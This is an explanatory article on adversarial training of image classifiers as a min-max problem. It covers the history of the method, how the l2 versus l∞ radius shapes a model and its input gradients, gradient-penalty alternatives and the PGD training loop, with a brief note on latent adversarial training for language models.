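# Adversarial training as a min-max objective: what the radius of the l2 ball does to a model and its representations

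## What is adversarial training, and why is it written as a min-max problem?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make the model fail. For each training image, the procedure searches a small neighbourhood for the alteration that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to classify the altered image correctly. Researchers devised the method to defend neural networks against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a model gets them wrong. They have since found a second use for it, because networks trained this way respond to different features from ordinary networks, even on unaltered images. How much they differ depends on the neighbourhood's radius, ε.

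### Ordinary training

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of pixel values, x, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. It computes these probabilities through layers of arithmetic that depend on adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on x when the true label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label, so it is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows large as the probability approaches 0.

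The quantity one would like to make small is the expected loss over every image the network might meet, which statisticians call the risk:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Here D is the distribution that images and labels come from. D is unknown, so training instead minimises the average loss over a finite set of examples, called the empirical risk, as *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya, 2019) explains. Neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the derivative of the loss with respect to θ and moves θ a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A model trained this way is called a standard model.

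The same backward calculation also gives the derivative of the loss with respect to x, called the input gradient. It has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. Attacks on networks rely almost entirely on this gradient, which ordinary training does not use. (Researchers also use "input gradient" for the derivative of a class score with respect to the input.) The representation R(x) is the vector of activations in the network's penultimate layer. The last layer only applies a linear rule to R(x), so the network's answer cannot depend on any information about the image that R(x) has lost.

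### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a network with a low average loss can misclassify an image after a tiny change to it, contrary to the assumption that the network will keep favouring the right class within some small radius of a training image. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the change r of smallest Euclidean length that makes the network assign the wrong label to x + r, with every pixel kept in its legal range. They could not solve this exactly, so they approximated the solution with a general-purpose optimiser. This worked on every image they tried, for every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labels all the altered images "ostrich".

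Their comparison with random noise mattered most for later work. One of their networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an average adversarial distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and a standard deviation of 0.3 produced a 5% error rate. Harmful directions exist around practically every image, but random sampling almost never hits them. Networks also partly share these directions. Examples built against one MNIST model fooled another between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair, and some fooled networks trained on a separate set of images.

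Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and, with it, a much cheaper attack. Take a linear model with weights w. Adding η to the input changes the output by w·η. If the attacker may move each pixel by at most ε, the best choice is η = ε·sign(w), and the output then shifts by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m the average size of a weight. The change to any one pixel stays at ε however big the image is, while the shift in the output grows with n. Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, with the input gradient in place of w:

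$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and it takes one gradient computation. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images.

The FGSM attack has held up better than the explanation that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that an image and its FGSM counterpart usually lie in different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more along the line between them than along a line in a random direction. The linearity explanation predicts the opposite. Theoretical work on adversarial examples continues, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), but adversarial training only requires a way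 to find these inputs, not an explanation of why they exist.

### The min-max objective

Both teams fed adversarial examples back into training. Szegedy and colleagues did it mainly to improve ordinary test accuracy, and saw a gain only when they perturbed the outputs of hidden layers as well as the input. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed the input, and trained on a loss that was half clean and half adversarial. Error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They remarked that the procedure could be seen as minimising the worst-case error under an adversary's changes, and it is this reading that the now-standard objective makes exact:

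$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner problem is an attack on a single input. With the network held fixed, it finds the perturbation δ, no longer than ε, that makes the loss on x + δ as large as possible. The label y stays the same, which assumes people would judge that no change of size ε alters what the picture shows. The outer problem is training, which chooses θ to minimise the average of these worst losses. When ε = 0, the only permitted perturbation is zero, and the formula reduces to ordinary risk minimisation.

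In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the training program runs an attack against the current network, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and projects the result back onto the ball after each one. The program then replaces the images with their attacked versions, keeps the labels, and takes one ordinary training step on θ. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies computing the gradient at the attacked input, though its conditions hold only approximately for neural networks. The program runs a new attack for each batch because the network has changed, and the perturbation that was previously worst may now be harmless.

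For a linear classifier one can do the inner maximisation on paper, and the answer is a good guide to what the objective asks for. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the loss be ζ(−y(w·x + b)), with ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ); this is logistic regression. If the adversary may move each pixel by at most ε, the worst perturbation lowers y(w·x + b) by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

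$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x + b)\big)$$

(Goodfellow and colleagues print this with y outside the whole bracket, which gives the right sign only when y = +1.) A margin replaces the adversary in this formula, so each image must lie on the correct side of the boundary with ε‖w‖₁ to spare. Larger weights increase the required margin, so training favors dropping any pixel that helps classification less than it increases the model's vulnerability. The effect resembles an ordinary penalty on large weights, but it sits inside the loss and fades once the model classifies an image correctly with plenty of room. Without adversarial training, a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under this attack at ε = 0.25.

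Training on random noise replaces the maximum over δ with an average over random δ. For a linear model, the change in output, w·δ, then averages to zero, so most noisy copies of an image are about as easy to classify as the original, and some are easier. Goodfellow and colleagues ran this as a control, using noise with the same maximum size as their adversarial perturbations. Two noise-trained networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on FGSM examples, about the same as the undefended network. The maximum loss is never smaller than the average, so a low worst-case loss implies a low average loss under noise, but not the reverse.

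### From Wald to Mądry

The idea of choosing whatever does best in the worst case is much older than neural networks. The statistician Abraham Wald outlined it in 1939 and gave it a general form in *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950). In his setup, a statistician must pick a decision rule without knowing which distribution produced the data. Each rule has a risk under each possible distribution, and a minimax solution is a rule whose largest risk is as small as possible. Wald read this as a two-player game in which Nature picks the distribution and the experimenter picks the rule. He conceded that one can hardly say Nature wants the experimenter to lose, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did. In computer security, there may be a real opponent. Wald's opponent also picks one distribution for the whole problem, whereas in adversarial training the maximum is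 inside the expectation, so the adversary picks a separate perturbation for each image.

Robust optimisation carried worst-case reasoning into planning and engineering. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) describes its central device, the uncertainty set. The user specifies the values that the uncertain data might take, without assigning them probabilities, and optimises for the worst. The guide traces the first published study to Soyster's 1973 model of linear problems. Later researchers looked for less conservative sets that still left the problem solvable. *Solution of Robust Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) credits the breakthrough to Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's work from the 1990s on, which included ellipsoidal sets. The l2 ball of adversarial training (all inputs whose Euclidean distance from x is at most ε) is the simplest kind of ellipsoid. The application to learning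 also has a precedent in regression, where Gambella and colleagues describe a method that fits coefficients against the worst noise matrix that could be added to the inputs.

Two groups applied the min-max form to deep networks in 2015. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, stated adversarial training as a min-max problem with a norm bound ε. They also tried a version that perturbs the output of the network's lower layers instead of the image, and the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives both formulas. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, also linked adversarial training to robust optimisation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) later made the min-max formula the centre of their work in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and most later studies cite their version.

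Part of Mądry and colleagues' contribution was an argument about guarantees. Earlier defences, such as training a network on another network's softened outputs, had aimed at particular attacks, and no one could say which attacks they ruled out. Mądry and colleagues proposed to fix the set of allowed perturbations first. If the worst loss over that set is small, no perturbation in it fools the network, including those that no known attack would find. With cross-entropy, if the worst-case loss on an image is below log 2, about 0.69, the true label has a probability above one half at every point of the ball, so the network labels every point correctly. If the worst-case loss averages 0.07 over all images, it can reach 0.69 on at most about a tenth of them.

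The argument holds for the true maximum, but an attack only gives a lower bound on it. Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy against FGSM at ε = 0.7. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an adversary who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label, so the attack was too weak to find the worst case. They also found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε had no resistance to PGD, which suggests caution about the 17.9% that Goodfellow and colleagues measured with the same one-step attack they had trained on. The second part of Mądry and colleagues' contribution was therefore experimental evidence that PGD gets close enough to the maximum to be useful. Their MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes,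 the figure was only 45.8% at ε = 8 (on pixel values from 0 to 255), so their model for photographs was still far from the goal that the guarantee described.

All of these models were trained against l∞ balls, in which each pixel's value can change by up to ε independently of the others. Mądry and colleagues chose l∞ balls because earlier work had used them, and noted that better measures of visual similarity were still needed. Studies of what robust networks represent have mostly used l2 balls.

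In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the weights of their adversarially trained network were more localised and easier to interpret. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues used adversarial training to shape what a network learns. They kept the min-max objective, with an l2 ball, but treated it as a prior, which is a restriction the researcher places on the features a network may learn. Convolutional layers similarly build in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. People do not notice small perturbations, so a network that must also ignore them cannot rely on some of the features that people cannot see. Engstrom and colleagues expected the remaining features to be closer to human perception.

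## What does an l2 ball of radius ε ask of a model?

A classifier is robust on an l2 ball of radius ε around an image if it gives the right label at every point within Euclidean distance ε of that image. For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the exact condition for this. For a neural network, the calculation is only approximate and gets less accurate as ε grows, but it explains why adversarial training affects the network's input gradients.

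### The linear case

Take a classifier that answers +1 when w·x + b is positive and −1 when it is negative. Its margin on an image with label y is m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is right. Adding δ to the image changes the margin by y(w·δ), and the adversary wants this change to be as negative as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is never larger in size than ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that size when δ is parallel to w. The worst perturbation is therefore δ = −yεw/‖w‖₂, and

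$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) = m - \varepsilon\|w\|_2$$

Against an l∞ adversary, the margin falls by ε‖w‖₁ instead, as in the logistic regression above. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that, for any norm, the margin falls by ε times the dual norm of w, the largest value w·δ can take when δ has length 1 in the original norm. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of the l∞ norm is the l1 norm.

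Suppose w = (3, 4) and the margin is 4. Then ‖w‖₂ = 5, and no l2 perturbation shorter than 4/5 = 0.8 can change the prediction. The absolute weights sum to 7, so no l∞ perturbation smaller than 4/7, about 0.57, can change it either. For an image labelled +1, the l2 adversary reaches the boundary by moving the pixels by −0.48 and −0.64, in proportion to their weights, while the l∞ adversary moves both by −4/7. Multiplying w and b by ten would raise the margin to 40 and ‖w‖₂ to 50, so the critical radius would still be 0.8 and rescaling the outputs would not make the model more robust.

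If w is instead (5, 0) and the margin is still 4, the l2 norm remains 5 and the l2 radius remains 0.8, but the l1 norm drops from 7 to 5 and the l∞ radius rises to 0.8. For a fixed l2 norm, l∞ training penalises a classifier for spreading its weight over many pixels, and l2 training does not. The same difference appears in regression. Ribeiro and colleagues describe l2 adversarial training as similar to ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients, and the l∞ version as similar to the Lasso, which sets many of them to zero. The radius is easier to choose than the penalty strength in those methods because one can set it without knowing how noisy the data are. In predicting traits of 504 wheat lines from their genomes, l∞ adversarial training with a default radius explained 35% of the variance, against 38% for a Lasso tuned by cross-validation, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

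Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, show how the l∞ radius changes which inputs a linear classifier uses. They study logistic regression on data that a linear rule can separate even after the perturbations. Gradient descent then makes the weights grow without limit, but Feng and Paudice prove that under l∞ adversarial training their direction converges, very slowly, to the one with the largest worst-case margin. This direction depends on the radius. One of their datasets has two examples, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1. With no adversary, the best direction is (2, 1)/√5, which uses both coordinates. With an l∞ radius of 1/4, it is (1, 0), which ignores the second coordinate, because the adversary can reduce that coordinate to zero in the first example.

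By contrast, an l2 ball reduces the margin of every length-1 weight vector in this example by exactly ε. The ranking of directions therefore stays the same, and (2, 1)/√5 remains the best at every radius below about 0.56, where its margin reaches zero. The l2 penalty alone therefore does not favor one pixel pattern over another when a linear rule cleanly separates the classes. The radius can change the best direction when classes overlap, and it can have a much larger effect in a network, whose sensitivity differs from image to image.

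### From weights to gradients

A deep network has many weight matrices rather than a single w. Penalising these weights overestimates what an adversary can do, because the worst cases of successive layers rarely coincide. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this problem on MNIST. Adversarial training at ε = 0.25 worked well, but an l1 penalty on the first layer's weights with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on the training set.

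The input gradient is a better substitute for w. Near x, the loss is approximately linear:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \nabla_x L\cdot\delta$$

Maximising the right-hand side over an l2 ball is the linear problem again, with the gradient in place of the weights, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2$$

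and the worst perturbation points along the gradient itself. For an l∞ ball, the last term is ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ and the worst perturbation follows the gradient's signs, which is the FGSM attack. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the result for every lp norm, and *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) had already derived a family of training penalties from the same expansion. To first order, then, the min-max objective asks for a low loss at each image and a small input gradient there, and ε sets the exchange rate between the two.

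The same step gives an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. If f(x) is the score whose sign decides the label, *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) estimates the distance as roughly |f(x)| divided by the dual norm of ∇ₓf(x). For the classifier with w = (3, 4), this gives the 4/5 and 4/7 found above. To keep the same label within a larger radius, a network must increase |f(x)| relative to the dual norm of its gradient.

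The first-order approximation can fail at large ε even for a linear classifier, because the logistic loss is curved. With a margin of 4 and ‖w‖₂ = 5, the loss is 0.018. At ε = 0.1, the approximation gives a worst-case loss of 0.027, close to the true value of 0.030. At ε = 0.8, it gives 0.090, but the perturbed image is now on the decision boundary, where the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The model is confident at x, so the loss is nearly flat there and the gradient doesn't reflect how steeply it rises closer to the boundary.

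When the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the approximation's error in an l2 ball is at most λε²/2. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) uses a bound of this kind to justify the approximation for small perturbations. The penalty term grows in proportion to ε and the possible error in proportion to ε², so for any curved network there is a radius beyond which the approximation is of little use. Mądry and colleagues found that at small ε, one gradient step usually landed close to the point that PGD found. As ε grew, the successful perturbations in their attacks correlated less with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed against it.

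Training can also make the approximation inaccurate. A network can learn to have a tiny or misleading gradient at each training image while its loss is high a short distance away. Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step FGSM examples had 61.58% accuracy under attack at an l∞ radius of 4/255. With the same method at 8/255, it had 0.00%, although it still classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly. Both accuracies under attack were measured with AutoAttack, a fixed set of varied attacks. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that AutoAttack became a standard test after masking had inflated the results of many earlier defences.

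The first-order approximation works well at small radii. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, some on adversarial examples and some with a gradient penalty of matching size, and the two groups had nearly the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability. Networks trained against PGD fell on the same trade-off curve as those trained with one-step methods. The attacks in this comparison could change each pixel by up to 0.5% of its range, about 1.3/255, which is a sixth of the 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used. The experiment therefore supports the approximation at radii well below those where others have seen it fail.

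### Training on the gradient penalty directly

If the inner maximum is roughly L + ε‖∇ₓL‖, we can minimise that sum directly instead of running an attack. The training program computes the loss, differentiates it with respect to the image, adds ε times the norm of that gradient to the loss, and then differentiates the total with respect to θ. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace the l2 version of this method to double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991 to improve ordinary test accuracy.

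For years, penalising the gradient had a poor reputation as a defence. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) called a penalty at the training points alone ineffective against adversarial examples. It got better results by also penalising the gradient at an attacked copy of each image, which again requires running an attack during training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues noticed another weakness. As training went on, the gradient norms of their networks fell on the training images but rose on the test images.

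Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) showed in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* that much of the trouble came from the networks used in earlier work. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Their loss was a weighted sum of cross-entropy and the l1 norm of the input gradient, computed only on unattacked images. They compared this network with one of the same design trained against a three-step PGD attack at an l∞ radius of 4/255.

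| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| PGD, three steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty achieved over 90% of the robust accuracy of PGD training in 63% of the time. The gap in robust accuracy is under half a point at 1/255 and about 4.5 points at 4/255, as one would expect from an approximation that gets worse with distance. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that the gap at the smaller radii might be wider if the PGD network had been trained at those radii. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to about 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

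Whether the gradient penalty worked depended on the activation function. Many older networks use ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. Newer ones often use GeLU, a smooth curve of similar shape. With a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, the gradient penalty gave 30.00% robust accuracy with GeLU but 6.82% with ReLU, and the ReLU version's clean accuracy fell to 16.94%. PGD training gave similar robust accuracy with both, at 32.64% with GeLU and 31.60% with ReLU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable, so gradient descent on a penalty that contains it is not guaranteed to work. This is a convincing explanation for the disappointing results of earlier attempts, although the researchers also found that the optimiser and a low starting learning rate mattered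 a great deal.

These results concern l∞ balls, since the l1 gradient norm is the penalty that matches an l∞ adversary. For an l2 ball, the matching penalty is the l2 norm of the gradient. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' smaller networks, the two norms rose and fell together almost perfectly, and penalising either gave the same trade-off once they adjusted for units. An l2 penalty would probably also work on a large smooth network, but the ImageNet experiment did not test this penalty.

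Later work has looked for substitutes that need even less computation. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, list penalties on the gradient, on the curvature of the loss and on its departure from a straight line, and point out that each needs extra derivatives with respect to the image, while their own method needs none. A ReLU network acts as a single linear map (plus a constant) on each region of inputs that switch on the same units. The pattern of active units, which the network computes anyway, yields a handful of directions in which the map is sensitive, and training penalises the network's response along them. On MNIST this matched three-step PGD training up to an l2 radius of 2% of the image's length, and 40-step training up to 1.2%, but fell behind at larger radii. An MNIST digit has a length of about 9, so 2%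 is an absolute radius of roughly 0.2. The experiment shows that training can do without both the attack and the input gradient, but only for perturbations small enough for the network to stay nearly linear, and so far only on handwritten digits.

### What a radius means in pixels

An image with d channel values (three per colour pixel, for red, green and blue) is a point in d-dimensional space. If the values are scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value by an amount a moves the image an l2 distance of a√d, and changing k values from 0 to 1 moves it a distance of √k. These two formulas let one picture any l2 radius as a change to the image.

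A 224×224 colour image, the usual size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. An l2 radius of 3 therefore allows every value to change by 3/388, or about two steps on the usual 256-level scale (2/255). The adversary can instead concentrate the change on nine values, which is enough to turn three black pixels white. CIFAR-10 images have 32×32×3 = 3,072 values, with a square root of about 55.4, so a radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by about 2.3/255, or a single value to change by half its range.

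| Image | l2 radius | Same change to every value | Values that can move from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28×28 | 4.5 | 41/255 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32×3 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32×3 | 1.74 (corner of the l∞ ball of 8/255) | 8/255 | 3 |
| ImageNet, 224×224×3 | 3 | 2/255 | 9 |
| ImageNet, 224×224×3 | 6.09 (corner of the l∞ ball of 4/255) | 4/255 | 37 |

On CIFAR-10, the l∞ ball of radius 8/255 is a box whose corners lie at an l2 distance of 1.74 from the centre, well outside the l2 ball of radius 0.5. The l2 ball also extends beyond the faces of the box, because a single value can change by about 128/255 within it. Neither ball contains the other, so robustness in one does not guarantee robustness in the other.

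Comparisons between the two norms can mislead for the same reason. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) attributes the popularity of l∞ balls to the fact that they allow the widest range of perturbations for a given ε. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) argues similarly that an l∞ adversary smooths a network the most, because the l1 norm of a gradient is never smaller than its l2 norm. Both statements are true when ε is the same number in both norms, but hardly anyone trains that way. Matching the size of the change per pixel requires an l2 radius √d times the l∞ radius. The l2 penalty is then at least as large as the l∞ penalty, because ‖g‖₁ is never more than √d‖g‖₂ for any gradient g. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used this conversion, and their l2 and l∞ curves nearly coincided. At the radii people usually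 use on CIFAR-10, 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l∞, the l2 adversary is much weaker.

An l2 radius also has no meaning without the image size. Enlarging a 32×32 image to 224×224 by copying each pixel into a 7×7 block multiplies every l2 distance by seven without adding any information, so a radius of 0.5 on the small image corresponds to 3.5 on the large one. A radius of 0.5 on the large image, spread evenly, would change each value by only a third of one brightness step. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images in this way and trained a network at each size. With the per-pixel change held fixed, the vulnerability of ordinary networks grew in proportion to √d, where d is the number of input values. Strong enough adversarial training removed this dependence on size.

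Differences in pixel scale also make radii hard to compare. A radius of 3 on values from 0 to 1 is a radius of 765 on values from 0 to 255. Many programs also divide the values by their standard deviation before passing them to the network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report their training radii in these rescaled units, so comparing them with others requires multiplying by about 0.2. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correct for the rescaling by dividing ε by 0.225 inside their penalty. Johnson and Rim measure ε relative to the l2 norm of the image, so their absolute radius is smaller for dark pictures than for bright ones. Radii from different studies are comparable only after accounting for both image size and pixel scale.

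### A stand-in for "looks the same"

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier's label should stay fixed within a very small l∞ ball, because an 8-bit image file discards any difference below 1/255. This argument applies only to radii below that threshold.

Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how different two images look to people. For a 224×224 image, a ball of radius 3 includes a faint uniform tint that nobody would notice. Adding three white specks to a black background moves the image just as far, but a careful viewer would notice them. Many harmless changes lie far outside the ball. Brightening every value by 0.05 moves the image a distance of 19, more than six times the radius, and shifting a finely textured photograph sideways by one pixel can move it further still. Adversarial training within the ball does not require a network to ignore these larger changes.

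At large radii, the ball can include changes that alter the picture's meaning. An l2 radius of 4.5 on MNIST is enough to draw a solid line twenty pixels long, and Mądry and colleagues remarked that perturbations of this size could confuse people too. Johnson and Rim complain that conventional budgets now go well beyond imperceptible changes. This is a problem for the security argument, but less of one for someone who uses ε as a training setting to shape a network's features. Even then, the objective trains the network to keep a label that a person might no longer give, which lowers accuracy.

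The l2 ball is useful mostly because it is simple. It treats all directions in pixel space alike, and its worst first-order perturbation is the gradient scaled to length ε. This preserves the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, whereas the l∞ version keeps only their signs. These properties make the l2 ball convenient for studying what a network responds to.

### Balls in other spaces

In 2020, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed perceptual adversarial training, which measures the distance between images with a neural network instead of comparing their pixels directly. They used LPIPS, a distance computed by running two images through an image classifier and comparing the activations in several layers. LPIPS matches people's judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. The min-max objective keeps its form, but the adversary may now make any change that leaves the two sets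 of activations within ε of each other, including small shifts and changes of colour that an l2 ball of ordinary size excludes. Laidlaw and colleagues reported that their models resisted several kinds of attack that they had not trained against. The inner problem is harder, because there is no simple formula for projecting onto an LPIPS ball. The network can also miss differences that people see, so a small LPIPS distance doesn't prove that two images look the same.

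Language models also need a different space, because they read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be moved by a distance of 0.1. The model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and then computes further vectors, called hidden activations, layer by layer. Latent adversarial training adds the worst δ within a ball, often an l2 ball, to the hidden activations and trains the model to behave well despite it. A similar method perturbs the embeddings instead. Casper and colleagues found in 2024 that perturbing hidden activations usually gave better resistance to unfamiliar attacks, and better clean performance, than perturbing the input. Later that year, Sheshadri and colleagues used a version aimed at specific harmful behaviours to make chat models more resistant to prompts meant to bypass their safety training. The idea comes from earlier work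 on image classifiers, where *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) showed that it penalises the gradient with respect to the hidden features, by the same dual-norm argument as before. The radius is harder to interpret than in pixel space, because a perturbed activation may correspond to no text that anyone could write. It is also easier to evade, since Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks with unbounded hidden units made their activations so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered.

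## How is the min-max problem solved in practice?

Computing the inner maximum exactly is infeasible for a deep network of useful size. Adversarial training therefore runs a short search with projected gradient descent (PGD) and treats the point it reaches as the worst one. Much of what can go wrong in training comes from the difference between this point and the true worst one.

### The training loop

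For an l2 ball of radius ε and pixel values between 0 and 1, the training program handles each batch of images as follows:

1. Add a random perturbation δ, no longer than ε, to each image.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the perturbed image and move δ a fixed distance α along it, so that δ becomes δ + αg/‖g‖₂.
3. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε without changing its direction. This is the projection onto the ball.
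4. Clip any pixel of x + δ that has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Update the weights θ with one ordinary training step on the perturbed images and their original labels.

(The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slight misnomer. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

Suppose an image has two pixels, ε = 1 and α = 0.7. For simplicity, suppose also that the search starts at δ = (0, 0) and no pixel needs clipping. If the first gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the step is 0.7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.42, 0.56). This point is 0.7 from the centre, so the projection doesn't change it. If the gradient there is (4, 3), the second step adds (0.56, 0.42) and δ reaches (0.98, 0.98). Its length is 1.39, so the projection divides both entries by 1.39, which gives (0.71, 0.71), on the edge of the ball. A single step of length 1 along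 the first gradient would have ended at (0.6, 0.8).

The attack divides the gradient g by its length ‖g‖₂ because that length varies widely. When the network is confident about an image, the loss around it is nearly flat, and an unscaled step would barely change δ. The l∞ version of the attack avoids this problem by using only the gradient's signs. Clipping pixels to between 0 and 1 cannot push δ back out of the ball, because the original pixels lie in that range and clipping only moves the altered ones closer to them.

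Researchers choose the number and size of the steps. Engstrom and colleagues trained their networks at ε = 3 with seven steps of 0.5. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, used nine l2 radii from 0.01 to 5, with three steps of 2ε/3 at each radius. The last column of the table gives the maximum distance the search can travel, as a multiple of the radius.

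| Training run | Ball | Steps | Step size | Furthest travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | l2, 3 | 7 | 0.5 | 1.17ε |
| Salman and colleagues, ImageNet | l2, 0.01 to 5 | 3 | 2ε/3 | 2ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | 7 | 2/255 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | l∞, 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 | 1.33ε |

All four searches can get from the centre of the ball to its edge, but only a search that can travel 2ε can reach any point in the ball from any other. Shorter steps follow a curved loss surface more closely, though.

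The radius alone does not determine the model. Engstrom's and Salman's groups each trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at ε = 3, but Engstrom's network classifies 57.90% of unaltered test images correctly and Salman's 62.83%. The groups used different attacks, but also different learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay, so the attack may not be the cause of the gap in accuracy.

Each attack step takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The weight update needs another pair of passes, so K-step training takes K + 1 pairs, compared with one for standard training. Three-step training should therefore take about four times as long as standard training, and seven-step training about eight times. The three-step run by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took 3.9 times as long per batch as standard training. Johnson and Rim measured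 a smaller increase per step on MNIST, where a standard pass through the training set took 5.4 seconds and each attack step added 2.65 seconds, possibly because an attack step does not need derivatives for the weights. Their 40-step training took 110.5 seconds, about twenty times as long as standard training. The attack steps must run one after another because each starts from the result of the last.

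### How close PGD gets to the maximum

The loss has many local maxima as a function of δ, and PGD can stop at any of them. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images from 100,000 random points in the l∞ ball until the loss stopped rising. The final losses fell in a narrow range without outliers, for both standard and adversarially trained networks. But the end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball and lay in nearly perpendicular directions, with a dip in the loss between them. The loss therefore seems to have many separate maxima of similar height, so it hardly matters which one PGD reaches.

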